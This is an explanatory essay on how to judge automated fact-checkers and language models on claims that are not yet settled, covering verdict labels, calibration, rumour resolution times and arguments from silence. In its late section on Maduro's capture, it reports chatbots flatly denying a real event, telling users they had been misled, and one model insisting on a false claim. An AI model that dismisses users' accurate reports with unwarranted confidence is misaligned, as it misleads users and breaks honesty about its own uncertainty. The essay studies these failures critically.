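# Evaluating AI truthfulness on claims that cannot yet be refuted

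## Judging a claim before the answer is known

Automated fact-checkers are programs that judge claims, usually by searching for evidence and reading it with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers mostly test them on old claims that journalists have already ruled on. Users also bring them new claims, and the article, record or study that would refute a new claim may not exist yet. Evaluators then have to grade the model's answer before anyone knows the correct one.

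On 15 September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan told Fox News viewers that the COVID-19 virus "is a man-made virus created in the lab". A day later, *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory* (Funke, 2020) rated the claim "Pants on Fire", the harshest rating of the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, arguing that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation. Facebook labelled the clip false. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, the company began to remove posts that made the claim, according to a later update to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020).

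On 17 May 2021 PolitiFact withdrew its rating because other experts now disputed what its sources had asserted, and called the claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". On 26 May Facebook stopped removing the claim, citing "ongoing investigations". (Accounts of this popular example tend to differ on dates. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) puts the removals in April 2020, ten months before Facebook's own log does.) Over those eight months, confidence in the evidence against the claim had dropped, although the claim was the same and nobody had shown it to be true.

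The question was still open in June 2025, when WHO (2025) reported that its expert panel lacked much of the information it needed and that all hypotheses "must remain on the table". The hypotheses were not equally well supported, however, since the same panel found that the available evidence supports a jump from animals to humans, according to Global News (2025). A leak would also not mean that the virus was manufactured, because a natural virus can escape from a laboratory that studies it. In a 2020 ruling, Funke rejected Yan's claim but left open the possibility of such an escape.

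A claim's *claim time* is the date someone made it, and a fair judgment of the claim can rely only on what could be known by then. Its *resolution* is the point at which credible evidence settles it as true or false, which some claims never reach. Yan's claim was made on 15 September 2020 and was still unresolved as of WHO's report.

### How an automated fact-checker reaches a verdict

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) describes the standard pipeline. The program picks out a claim worth checking and retrieves evidence, such as text, tables or other records that bear on the claim. It then predicts a verdict and produces a justification that explains how the evidence leads to that verdict. In newer systems, one language model may run the whole sequence. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026),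 the model splits a complex claim into sub-claims, reads the web pages that a search returns, writes the justification and gives the verdict. Some pipelines also look up whether anyone has already checked the claim, which saves work if the claim is recycled but finds nothing if it is new. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) lists this step in its outline of a long-running series of fact-checking competitions.

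The verdict is usually one of three labels. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) applied them to 185,445 claims that annotators had written by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. A claim is *supported* if the evidence gives strong reason to believe it, *refuted* if the evidence gives stronger reason to believe it is false, and *not enough information* if nothing in Wikipedia could settle it. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because the programs often use evidence without verifying it. A verdict therefore describes how a claim relates to a body of evidence, and it is incomplete unless the reader knows which evidence was used and up to what date.

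The third label, *not enough information*, is the important one for unsettled claims, but its use differs between datasets. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", Thorne and colleagues advised FEVER's annotators to choose this label, since a page that calls the singer Colombian does not exclude dual citizenship. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) discuss the same claim in *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of 4,568 real-world claims from fact-checking organisations. They allow *refuted*, because so much is on record about Shakira that a Canadian connection would have turned up. Both rules are defensible. FEVER's depends on what the selected sentences establish, and AVeriTeC's on whether a reader would still feel doubt. But a model that follows one rule will be marked wrong on such claims under the other.

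Journalists' own labels have the same problem. PolitiFact's *Health misinformation site promotes conspiracy about coronavirus* (February 2020) rated "False" the claim that scientists had engineered the virus in a lab, which is Yan's claim in slightly different words. PolitiFact reviewed this ruling too on 17 May 2021 and kept it because the claim "is unsubstantiated and lacks evidence", even though on the same day, with the same evidence available, it withdrew its rating of Yan's version because the claim was disputed. Schlichtkrull and colleagues instruct annotators to use *not enough evidence* where a fact-checker has called a claim false only because nothing supports it, but allow *refuted* where the evidence makes the claim unlikely.

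A machine can also return the third label, *not enough information*, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) tested a pipeline built on a nine-billion-parameter open-weights model on 293 claims, first with small stores of evidence in which almost any search would succeed. The pipeline wrongly answered *not enough information* on 34 claims that the evidence did decide. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those cases the model did not reach a verdict, and in the other 18 it did, but the program's validation rules overturned it. For example, one claim held that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model's reasoning correctly identified the sentence that refutes this, but its output had "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage backed a supporting verdict, a validation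 rule changed the answer to *not enough information*.

The pipeline also has trouble with new claims, because it can refute a claim only by finding a source that contradicts it. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) point out in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that misinformation surges when credible information is scarce. The first document to contradict a false claim may be the fact-check itself, in which case a program that runs before the fact-check is published has no contradicting source to retrieve.

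### Unrefuted, unverified, unverifiable, unknown

"Not enough evidence" can therefore stand for several situations, and they call for different behaviour from a model.

A claim is *unrefuted* when no credible evidence has yet shown it to be false. This is a very weak property, because it belongs to every true claim and every false one that nobody has looked into. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example of the claim that Kenya's COVID-19 curfew was the country's first nationwide curfew since independence. A search turns up no earlier one, but an old curfew might well have left no record online.

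A claim is *unverified* when nobody has established whether it is true or false. PolitiFact's May 2021 wording put Yan's claim in this category. All unverified claims are unrefuted, but so are well-confirmed truths. A *rumour*, as researchers use the term, is an unverified statement in circulation that matters to the people who pass it on, and it may turn out to be true.

*Unverifiable in principle* is a much stronger label, meaning that no evidence, at any date, could settle the claim. Guo and colleagues give the example "Cubist art is beautiful." People apply this label too readily. The same survey lists "I woke up at 7 am today" as uncheckable, but that claim is either true or false, and a witness could settle it. The evidence is just not easy to get. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discard predictions, along with opinions, as unverifiable. But their own example, that the price of crude oil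 will rise next year, is only unverified, since anyone can look up the answer later. Excluding predictions is a real loss for this subject, because they are among the clearest examples of claims that nobody can refute yet.

Finally, a claim may be *already settled by evidence that the model lacks*. GPT-2-XL, an early language model from OpenAI, was trained on web text collected up to December 2017, so its training data could not include the news that Kanye West was running for US president in 2020. A search tool fixes this, but it doesn't help with a claim that nobody has settled yet. An evaluator who confuses the two cases will reward a model for lacking information, because answering "not enough evidence" to every claim about events after 2017 can look like good caution.

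### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate two virtues that everyday speech runs together. In their notation, for any statement $S$,

$$\text{Truthful}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)), \qquad \text{Honest}: \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)).$$

A system is *truthful* when its statements match the world and *honest* when they match its beliefs. Honesty extends naturally to confidence, so an honest system does not sound surer than it is. Whether language models have beliefs at all is contested, but Evans and colleagues would ascribe to a system whatever beliefs best predict what it does when it is acting competently. A system is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence prove true.

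None of the three guarantees another. Suppose there are rumours that a company will close ten of its factories, and that seven of them do close. (Ten is far too few to measure calibration, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.)

- One model names exactly the seven that close, at 60% confidence each, because its operator told it to repeat a list. Privately, so to speak, it rates the list as wrong. Its statements are all true. It is not honest, and it is not calibrated either, since its 60% claims came true every time.
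- Another believes with 95% confidence that all ten will close, and says exactly that. It is honest, wrong about three factories, and badly overconfident.
- A third says "this one will close, 70%" about each of the ten. Seven do, so its calibration is perfect. But it has read the company's plans and has no doubt which three are safe, so it is misreporting its beliefs, and three of its ten predictions are false.

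Evans and colleagues would base standards on truthfulness and not on honesty alone, because one can check a statement against the world without first working out what a machine believes. They also worry that a rule of honesty would give a system an incentive to believe falsehoods that benefit it. This seems right for settled claims, but truthfulness lacks its main advantage while a claim is unsettled, because there is nothing yet to check the statement against.

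Evans and colleagues propose judging such claims by whether they are *negligent falsehoods*, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators may use everything known, including facts that came to light later, to decide whether a statement is likely to be false, but they may judge negligence only on information that the system had, could easily have got, or should have received from its developer at the time. For example, an AI system selling hats might claim that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other systems in the same trade would have said something more accurate, which could include "I don't know".

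An acknowledged weakness of such a comparison is that systems with the same incentives may all tell the same falsehood. The comparison also has to account for when a statement was made. A model trained in 2026 would find fault with many statements from 2020, but that would not show that anyone could have found those faults in 2020.

When evaluators cannot settle a question at all, Evans and colleagues suggest treating overconfident statements as negligent and letting suitably cautious ones pass. Yan's flat assertion failed that standard when it was made. "Genetic analyses point to a natural origin, though some questions remain" met it in 2020 and still does. It is harder to judge a model that repeated, in September 2020, that the genome ruled out manipulation. Calling the model negligent seems unfair, because a paper in *Nature Medicine* supported the claim. A model that made the same claim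 in 2026 would be overconfident, because the dispute had long been on record.

### Two tests that look like one

Most tests of fact-checking compare a model's answer with the verdict that the claim eventually received. A different test could compare the answer with what the evidence supported when the claim was made.

Suppose that the evidence available at claim time makes each of a hundred claims 70% likely to be true. A perfect reader of that evidence, forced to answer "true" or "false", says "true" every time and gets about seventy right. A model that gets ninety-five right must have had other information, because no reasoning could extract that much from the same evidence. Lu and Setiawan distinguish two ways this happens in practice. The model's search may have returned pages published after the claim, or the model may have learned the outcome in training. A single accuracy figure doesn't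 show whether either happened, and they conclude that fact-checkers should be judged "on what they could have known at claim time".

Scoring by the final verdict still has much in its favor. It takes few resources and relies little on the evaluator's judgment, and people who consult a fact-checker want the truth. The objection to it largely goes away when there are many claims and nobody can know the outcomes when the model answers, because whoever weighs the evidence best should also score best on outcomes. The problem lies with tests built from claims whose verdicts were already known.

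Scoring by the evidence available when a claim was made is also difficult, because someone has to reconstruct what a reader could have found on a given day, and competent people may disagree about what it showed. On 16 September 2020, a panel judging Yan's claim would have had the *Nature Medicine* analysis, several statements from public health bodies, and Yan's own manuscript, which had no clear sign of peer review. The panel could reasonably have split between *refuted* and *not enough evidence*. A test based on PolitiFact's rating would have hidden that disagreement without resolving it. Its correct answer would have been *refuted* until 17 May 2021, and *not enough evidence* would have fitted better from then on. Likewise, whether Facebook was wrong to call the claim "debunked" in February 2021 depends on the evidence available that month, not on its reversal in May.

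A claim that never resolves has no final verdict to score against, and test-builders tend to leave such claims out. Even Lu and Setiawan, who take great care over dates, drop AVeriTeC's *not enough evidence* claims and experiment only on those judged supported or refuted.

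## How rumours are resolved and what silence shows

Some claims are resolved within hours and others never are. Researchers have tracked claims as they spread on social media, measuring how long they took to resolve and what people posted in the meantime. An automated fact-checker assessing a claim in its first hours has little besides such posts to use, so these measurements are a fair guide to the evidence available to it.

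### A rumour can be true

In *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, DiFonzo and Bordia (2007) give the widely accepted definition of rumours as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in ...". They add that rumours arise in ambiguous or threatening situations, where people use them to make sense of what is happening and manage the risk. A warning that a dam is about to burst is one example. By "unverified" they mean that the evidence for the statement is not secure and might not hold up under closer examination.

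A rumour can be true under this definition. In the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, one rumour was that the Allies had destroyed the city with a fine gasoline mist. Another was that the bomb's energy came from splitting small particles, which was correct. It was still a rumour because the people repeating it had no secure evidence for it.

A test that treats all rumours as false rewards programs for rejecting anything that sounds like hearsay. If every rumour in the test comes from a debunking website, a program that does this gets full marks whether or not it can tell true rumours from false ones. The same program would do badly on rumours collected before their outcomes were known, because many of those turn out to be true.

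It seems better to accept that good evidence sometimes supports a false statement than to hold, as DiFonzo and Bordia do, that a false statement can never have secure evidence behind it. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news media relied on New Orleans's mayor and police chief to report rapes and killings in the city as fact, and the reports later proved unsubstantiated. DiFonzo and Bordia class these reports as false rumours. But a mayor and a police chief would have looked like good sources that week, and the same reports would presumably have counted as news if they had been right, so the label depends on the outcome.

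### Nine news events on Twitter

Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, collected rumours before knowing how they would turn out. The team began saving tweets as soon as its journalists flagged an event. The study, part of the PHEME research project on the truthfulness of online content, covered nine news events from 2014 and 2015, including the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting in Paris, the siege of a café in Sydney, and Vladimir Putin's ten-day absence from public view.

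The journalists then marked which of the widely retweeted posts were rumours. They grouped posts about the same story and judged whether the story had proved true, proved false or stayed unverified. Where they could, they also identified a *resolving tweet*, the post they judged to have settled the matter. This makes the data unusually useful, because researchers can treat a rumour as unverified up to that tweet and as true or false only afterwards. The journalists did this work after the facts had come out, so hindsight may have influenced which posts they recognised as rumours, though not what the posts said.

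Zubiaga and colleagues randomly sampled 330 threads, each consisting of a tweet that introduced or discussed a rumour and the replies to it. The rumour proved true in 159 threads, proved false in 68, and stayed unverified in 103. It was therefore unresolved in nearly a third of the threads and true in 70% of the rest. That 70% may not apply to rumours in general, because most of the threads come from breaking news, where early reports are often roughly right, and the team kept only posts that had drawn a good number of retweets.

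In the study by Zubiaga and colleagues, true rumours took a median of about 2 hours to resolve and false ones over 14. They attribute the difference to the greater difficulty of proving a negative. One rumour was that the singer Prince would play a secret show in Toronto that night. A video from the venue could have confirmed it immediately, but disproving it more or less meant waiting until the night was over.

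Before a rumour was resolved, replies on Twitter did little to show whether it was true. Crowdworkers labelled each reply as supporting the rumour, denying it, asking for more information or merely commenting. While rumours were unverified, stories with more support than denial outnumbered those with more denial, whether the rumours later proved true or false. The reverse held only for false rumours after the resolving tweet, even though Zubiaga and colleagues counted requests for more information as denials. Support also fell after a true rumour was confirmed, probably because people who accepted the confirmation had no reason to keep repeating the rumour, while sceptics kept expressing doubt.

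(The study's finer numbers on support are hard to use. It defines a "support ratio" as supporting tweets divided by all those that support or deny, which cannot be negative, but it reports a median of −0.072 for false rumours after resolution. The figures must come from some other formula. Individual crowdworkers also matched the majority label for support only 64% of the time.)

Other signals a program might use did no better. Before resolution, the median share of tweets that offered evidence was 89% for false rumours and 85% for true ones, counting as evidence not only links and pictures but also the poster's own reasoning and quotations from sources nobody could check. The median share of tweets that sounded fully certain was 62% for false rumours and 58% for true ones. The accounts with the most followers relative to the number they followed were nearly all news organisations, and they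 tended to support rumours regardless of the outcome. Among the tweets that started threads, none in the data denied a false rumour before it was resolved, so a program that retrieved those tweets in the first hours would have found nothing to contradict the claim.

### What the age of a rumour shows

Because true rumours resolve faster, the age of an unresolved rumour is itself evidence about whether it is true. A simple model shows how strong this evidence could be. Take the 159 true and 68 false threads as the starting point. Assume that rumours of each kind resolve at a constant rate, as radioactive atoms decay, so that half of the remaining true ones resolve every 2 hours and half of the remaining false ones every 14. Then the chance that a rumour is true, given that it is still unresolved after $t$ hours, is

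$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{unresolved at }t)=\frac{159\cdot 2^{-t/2}}{159\cdot 2^{-t/2}+68\cdot 2^{-t/14}}.$$

| Hours since first post | True, still unresolved | False, still unresolved | Chance that the rumour is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 159 | 68 | 70% |
| 2 | 79.5 | 61.6 | 56% |
| 5 | 28.1 | 53.1 | 35% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 41.4 | 11% |

The odds that the rumour is true halve every 2 hours and 20 minutes, and fall below even after just under three hours. So a fact-checker that said "probably true" at the start and "probably false" that evening could have been right both times, even though nobody published anything about the claim in between.

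The model is crude, but its constant rates are a fairly minor problem compared with some of its other assumptions. Zubiaga and colleagues found that the vast majority of true rumours resolved within five hours, and the model gives 82%. They found that false rumours resolved slowly at first, many only after 15 to 20 hours, whereas the model has 39% of them resolved by hour ten. In the extreme case where no false rumour resolves by then, the chance at ten hours would be 7% instead of 11%.

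The medians are less certain, because the journalists found a resolving tweet for only 129 of the 227 threads that proved true or false. Some of the others may have resolved weeks later or away from Twitter, and if many of those were true, the real decline is slower than the model's. The threads are also not independent, since several can discuss the same story. The 330 threads cover 140 stories, of which only 41 have a resolving tweet, so a few big stories could shift the medians considerably.

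The most serious flaw is leaving out the 103 unverified threads. The formula applies only to rumours that will eventually resolve, and at hour ten nobody knows which ones those are. With the 103 included, about 149 threads are still open at that point, of which 5 will prove true, 41 will prove false and 103 will stay unverified. If all 103 were in fact false, the chance that an open rumour is true is 3%. If all were true, it is 72%, and if they were true as often as the resolved threads, it is 52%. We cannot tell from the data which of these is closest. The 11% figure is therefore only the chance that a rumour still open at ten hours will turn out to be true if someone later settles it.

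A test-builder who drops unresolved claims is asking that narrower question too, usually without mentioning it.

### How long a correction takes

A published fact-check takes longer than a resolving tweet, which can be a single post that journalists later recognise as decisive. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) examines 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated stories about the 2022 US midterm elections. Research organisations had logged the stories as they appeared, so the study could also count those that nobody checked, which an archive of fact-checks would omit.

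Two of the researchers searched Google for fact-checks of each story and found them for only 63 of the 135, or 47%. The median fact-check came out four days after the story first appeared on Twitter. By the time a fact-check was published, an average of 79% of the posts spreading the story had gone out. The study accepted only pages that called themselves fact-checks and came from outlets rated credible and unbiased. Ordinary news reports may well have settled some of the stories sooner.

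Coverage also depended heavily on the kind of claim. Fact-checkers addressed all 9 stories about supposedly improbable election results, but only 6 of the 32 about obstacles to voting.

Community Notes, the programme on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write corrections under posts, is faster but still takes most of a day. A note becomes visible to everyone only if enough other volunteers rate it as helpful. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours from the post to the first note and another 7.2 hours from the note to a verdict on it, but 87.9% of the notes never got enough ratings for a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026) found shorter waits for health posts, with medians of 6.1 to 7.1 hours for the first note and 6.4 to 7.3 for the verdict, depending on whether the post contained text, images or video.

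X has allowed AI programs to write notes since July 2025, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), but it is too early to credit them with the improvement because the two studies used different samples. Writing notes faster also does not shorten the wait for ratings. *Needs More Ratings* cites earlier findings that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has occurred, and that 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one.

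Informal corrections arrive much sooner. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that the median fact-checking reply appeared after six minutes, against 9.7 hours for the first note. Posts that eventually displayed a note had collected a median of 15.5 such replies by the time of the first note. A misleading post is therefore often contradicted almost immediately, but nobody has vetted these replies, and PHEME gives reason to doubt that replies in general separate true rumours from false ones at this stage.

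Professional fact-checking is shrinking. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 10 projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. With fewer checkers, more false claims will probably go unanswered, which would make the lack of an answer less informative.

### "If that were true, I would have heard about it"

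People often treat silence as evidence. Written out in full, the reasoning has three premises:

- *Reporting*: if the claim were true, someone reliable would have reported it by now.
- *Reach*: if someone had reported it, the report would have reached me.
- *Silence*: no such report has reached me.

It is often reasonable to conclude from silence that a claim is probably false, even though logic textbooks list "arguments from ignorance" among the fallacies. Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, gives the example of a sports fan who worries that the team will trade its star player. The fan can reasonably conclude from the absence of news that no trade has happened yet, because sports reporters cover trades closely and the fan keeps up with their reporting.

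Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, has written about this inference at length, including in the chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) list his five conditions for it. The person must rely on a source, which must cover the subject reliably and have had enough time to find and publish the news. The source must have been silent, and the person must be receptive, meaning that they would have taken in a report if there had been one. The first three conditions belong to the reporting premise above, and receptivity belongs to reach. Pedersen and Kallestrup also discuss the philosopher Axel Gelfert's point that news often passes along a chain, from a reporter to a global agency to a national one. A break anywhere in that chain stops the news from reaching the person at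 the end.

The reporting premise fails more often than people expect. Goldberg once told a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard about it. The decline was real but had received little coverage. Goldberg warns that the shortcut assumes that the facts are easy to observe, that competent reporters would manage to publish them, and that the reader would come across the reports on an ordinary day. All three assumptions are weak for a slow change spread over many countries.

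How much should silence count, then? Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments and not unsound ones. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extend this into a general theory in which the strength of an argument depends on its content. Write $n$ for "nothing heard". Bayes' rule gives

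$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid n)}{P(\text{false}\mid n)}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(n\mid\text{true})}{P(n\mid\text{false})}.$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much the silence should change our belief in the claim. If silence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1 and our belief should not change. The standard example is Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot orbiting the sun, since we would see no sign of it whether or not it existed. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly silence counts against the claim.

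The premises translate directly into this ratio. Let $r$ be the probability that a reliable source would have reported a true claim by now, and $s$ the probability that such a report would have reached the person judging it. If nobody reliable ever reports a false claim as true, then

$$\frac{P(n\mid\text{true})}{P(n\mid\text{false})}=1-rs.$$

Suppose that $r$ is 0.99 and $s$ is 0.95. The ratio is about 0.06, and silence takes a claim from a 50% chance of being true to less than 6%. Now leave $r$ alone and lower $s$ to 0.1. The ratio rises to 0.90, and the same silence takes the claim only from 50% to 47%. A judge who would not have heard the news learns almost nothing from not hearing it, however certain the reporting was. (If reliable sources do sometimes report false claims as true, silence is worth a little less again.)

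Philosophers often set a stricter requirement called *epistemic closure*, which *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* states as "if p were true, then p would be known to be true". This is the limiting case of the formula, where $r$ and $s$ are both 1 and silence refutes the claim outright. News coverage almost never meets this requirement, so a likelihood ratio is more practical. In the PHEME model, the chance of still being unresolved at ten hours is 3% for a true rumour and 61% for a false one, which gives a ratio of about 0.05, at least among rumours that do get resolved.

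People also argue in reverse that if a claim were false, someone would have debunked it by now. The delays above suggest that this argument is usually weak. Of the election stories that Wack and colleagues studied, 53% never got a fact-check. Even if we assume, in the argument's favour, that all the stories were false and that fact-checkers never refute a true one, the lack of a fact-check multiplies the odds that a story is true by only 1.9, however long we wait. For stories about obstacles to voting, the factor is 1.2. A missing Community Note is even weaker evidence. If all the posts for which somebody proposed a note were misleading, 91% of them would still have shown no note, so the absence of a note could raise the odds that a post is accurate by a factor of at most 1.1.

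Silence from fact-checkers is good evidence only where they cover nearly everything. They did so with the improbable election results, but nine cases is a small sample.

### Denying the capture of Maduro

On the night of 2 to 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), a CJR article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports that WIRED asked several AI chatbots about the attack hours later. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Perplexity answered that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* notes that Anthropic's and Google's chatbots,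 which WIRED also tested, did not make this mistake.

Both wrong answers are arguments from silence. The reporting premise was about as strong as it ever gets, since every major news outlet covers the capture of a head of state within hours, and these outlets had already done so. But the reach premise was false. CJR identifies the ChatGPT version only by its training cutoff, September 2024. A model with that cutoff has no information about January 2026 unless it searches the web, so $s$ was zero, the likelihood ratio was exactly 1, and the silence in its training data was no evidence of whether the capture had happened.

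A low starting probability was reasonable, because countries rarely capture each other's presidents. It would have justified an answer like "I have no record of this, but it may have happened after my training data end", but not a flat denial or telling users that they had been misled. The question itself was slight evidence that something had happened, since people ask about a president's capture far more often when there has been one.

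If a model has searched the news and could be expected to find any report, $s$ is close to 1, and finding nothing would be a strong reason to doubt the claim. If the model hasn't searched, "I found no reports" is worthless as evidence. The wording of the answer may be identical in both cases, so an evaluator needs a log of the searches to tell them apart.

It is less clear why the models did not search the web. WIRED called the errors "expected behavior" for systems with a knowledge cutoff, and Marcus likewise argues that language models on their own are stuck in the past. CJR disagrees, because ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concludes that the fault lay in the automated step that decides whether a question needs a search. Perplexity's spokesperson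 gave WIRED a similar explanation, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and had therefore used fewer resources on it.

Marcus found that ChatGPT had apparently been corrected within a couple of hours, and suspected that OpenAI had patched it. If so, the correct answer on 5 January is weak evidence of how the system usually behaves. But a patch that fast would not have involved retraining, so CJR's diagnosis still holds. The model needed to search because of its training cutoff, and it made the error because it did not search.

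A model that searches can still reject a true report. Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT on 5 January whether Donald Trump had captured Maduro. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but treated them as speculative and rejected the premise, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the event. ChatGPT had found the reports but discounted them, which is a failure of what Goldberg calls receptivity. Fakes about the real event may have contributed. The German broadcaster DW published a fact-check of misleading and AI-generated pictures of the arrest, and a careless reader could conclude from it that the arrest was fake too.

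The problem can also last beyond the first hours. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 on 6 January why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the prize, an award that had made headlines the previous year. The model made a false claim about the events and then insisted on it.

Even a model's training cutoff overstates how recent its knowledge is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked models who had most recently won recurring titles and compared the answers with the training cutoff, which is around 2023 for the OLMo 2 family of open models. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, named the current title-holder for 4% of the prompts, a real but older one for 81%, and an invented one for 15%. After further training on example conversations, models declined to answer 54% of the prompts and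 invented an answer for only 5%.

These models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over, but the reason behind them might. When training data are collected, there is little text about a recent event but years of text about its predecessors. So a model with no memory of an event before its cutoff cannot safely infer that the event didn't happen. For the last months before the cutoff, $s$ is well below 1.

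### When only unreliable sources have written

A program that looks up a new rumour will more often find many poor pages than none at all. This happens in a *data void*, a subject on which reliable sources have written nothing, so unreliable ones fill the search results. The program then fails to detect the reliable sources' silence, because it has pages to read and they agree with the claim.

Most breaking rumours start out in something like a data void. Two hours after a misleading health post appears, it typically has no Community Note, and a professional fact-check, if one ever comes, is probably days away. The program can still find the kind of material that Zubiaga and colleagues collected, in which people mostly supported the rumour, sounded certain and attached some sort of evidence. These features were about as common for false rumours as for true ones, so their likelihood ratio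 is close to 1. A program that counted them as support would accept nearly every rumour it checked.

Counting the pages that support a claim overstates the evidence if the pages copy one another. Suppose a page supporting a claim is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. Five pages written independently would then multiply the odds by 32, raising the claim's probability from 50% to 97%. Five pages that all repeat the same post provide no more evidence than the post itself, which would raise the probability only to 67%. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator has to trace where each page's author got the claim, which is harder than counting pages.

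Some voids close within a day, once reporters take an interest. Others last because the subject is too obscure for any reliable outlet to cover. Someone can also create a void on purpose by inventing a name for a disease or a scandal and publishing several pages that use it. Anyone who searches for that name will find only those pages, since nobody else has had reason to use it.

The reporting premise is the best guide to what the absence of a reliable source means. If the claim is that a bridge collapsed in a large city this morning, and a search at noon finds it only on anonymous accounts, the lack of news coverage counts heavily against it. But if the claim is that a small supplier quietly changed an ingredient last week, reliable sources would probably not have covered it even if it were true, so their silence is almost no evidence either way. The search results might look the same in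 both cases, with a few dubious pages supporting the claim and none contradicting it.

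## Refuting a claim that no source contradicts

Professional fact-checkers often reach a verdict despite search results like these, without the contradicting source that most automated fact-checkers need. They usually work out what led someone to make the claim, then show that it doesn't support the claim.

### Half a million sharks

On 19 December 2021, a post on the Facebook page "Unknown Facts" showed a jumping shark with the text "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine." PolitiFact rated the claim "False" less than three weeks later. Glockner and colleagues use it as their main example of a false claim that no document contradicts. If vaccine makers had been killing sharks on that scale, someone would probably have reported it. Since they weren't, nobody had much reason to publish a denial.

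The post did not explain what vaccines have to do with sharks. Nguyen (2022), in *COVID-19 vaccines won’t lead to the deaths of a half million sharks*, explained for PolitiFact that shark livers are rich in squalene, an oil that some vaccines, including one for flu, contain to strengthen the immune response. Nguyen then checked the ingredients of the COVID-19 vaccines and found that none of the nine in use around the world contained squalene. Three of the 137 that companies and universities had tried to develop listed it as an ingredient, but no regulator had approved any of them. The claim therefore relied on a false premise about the vaccines' ingredients.

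The fact-checking site Snopes had traced the number in 2020 to Shark Allies, a conservation group. A dose of a squalene-based vaccine needs about 10 milligrams of the oil, and a tonne of squalene takes 2,500 to 3,000 sharks. One dose for each of the world's 7.8 billion people would use about 78 tonnes, or roughly 200,000 sharks, and two doses would use over 400,000. The arithmetic is fine, but it assumes that everyone on Earth gets a vaccine made with squalene and that all the squalene comes from sharks. Shark Allies had attached caveats to the estimate, but several newspapers dropped them.

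The example is less clear-cut than Glockner and colleagues suggest. Nguyen's sources include an October 2020 *New York Times* article headlined "Coronavirus Vaccine Makers Are Not Mass-Slaughtering Sharks", a near-denial that a search in December 2021 could have found. Glockner and colleagues' description better fits the autumn of 2020, when the claim was new, but the premise wasn't clearly false then. Snopes counted at least five candidate vaccines based on shark squalene, and nobody knew which candidates would succeed, so a fair verdict would have been "not enough evidence". Even in January 2022, one squalene vaccine was about to enter the last phase of trials, so the claim, which used the word "could", was still not strictly impossible.

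A program that searched for the claim in 2020 would also have found respectable support, since Smithsonian Magazine repeated the estimate, correctly worded as a conditional. A program with strict rules could not have used the ingredient lists, because a list without squalene does not contradict a sentence that never mentions squalene. The instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), for example, require the model to answer "not enough information" whenever the evidence is missing or partial.

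### Attacking the claim or its basis

Glockner and colleagues call evidence *global counter-evidence* if it makes a claim impossible, whatever the claimant was relying on. For instance, official income statistics can refute the claim that the poorest Americans gained most in the 1980s.

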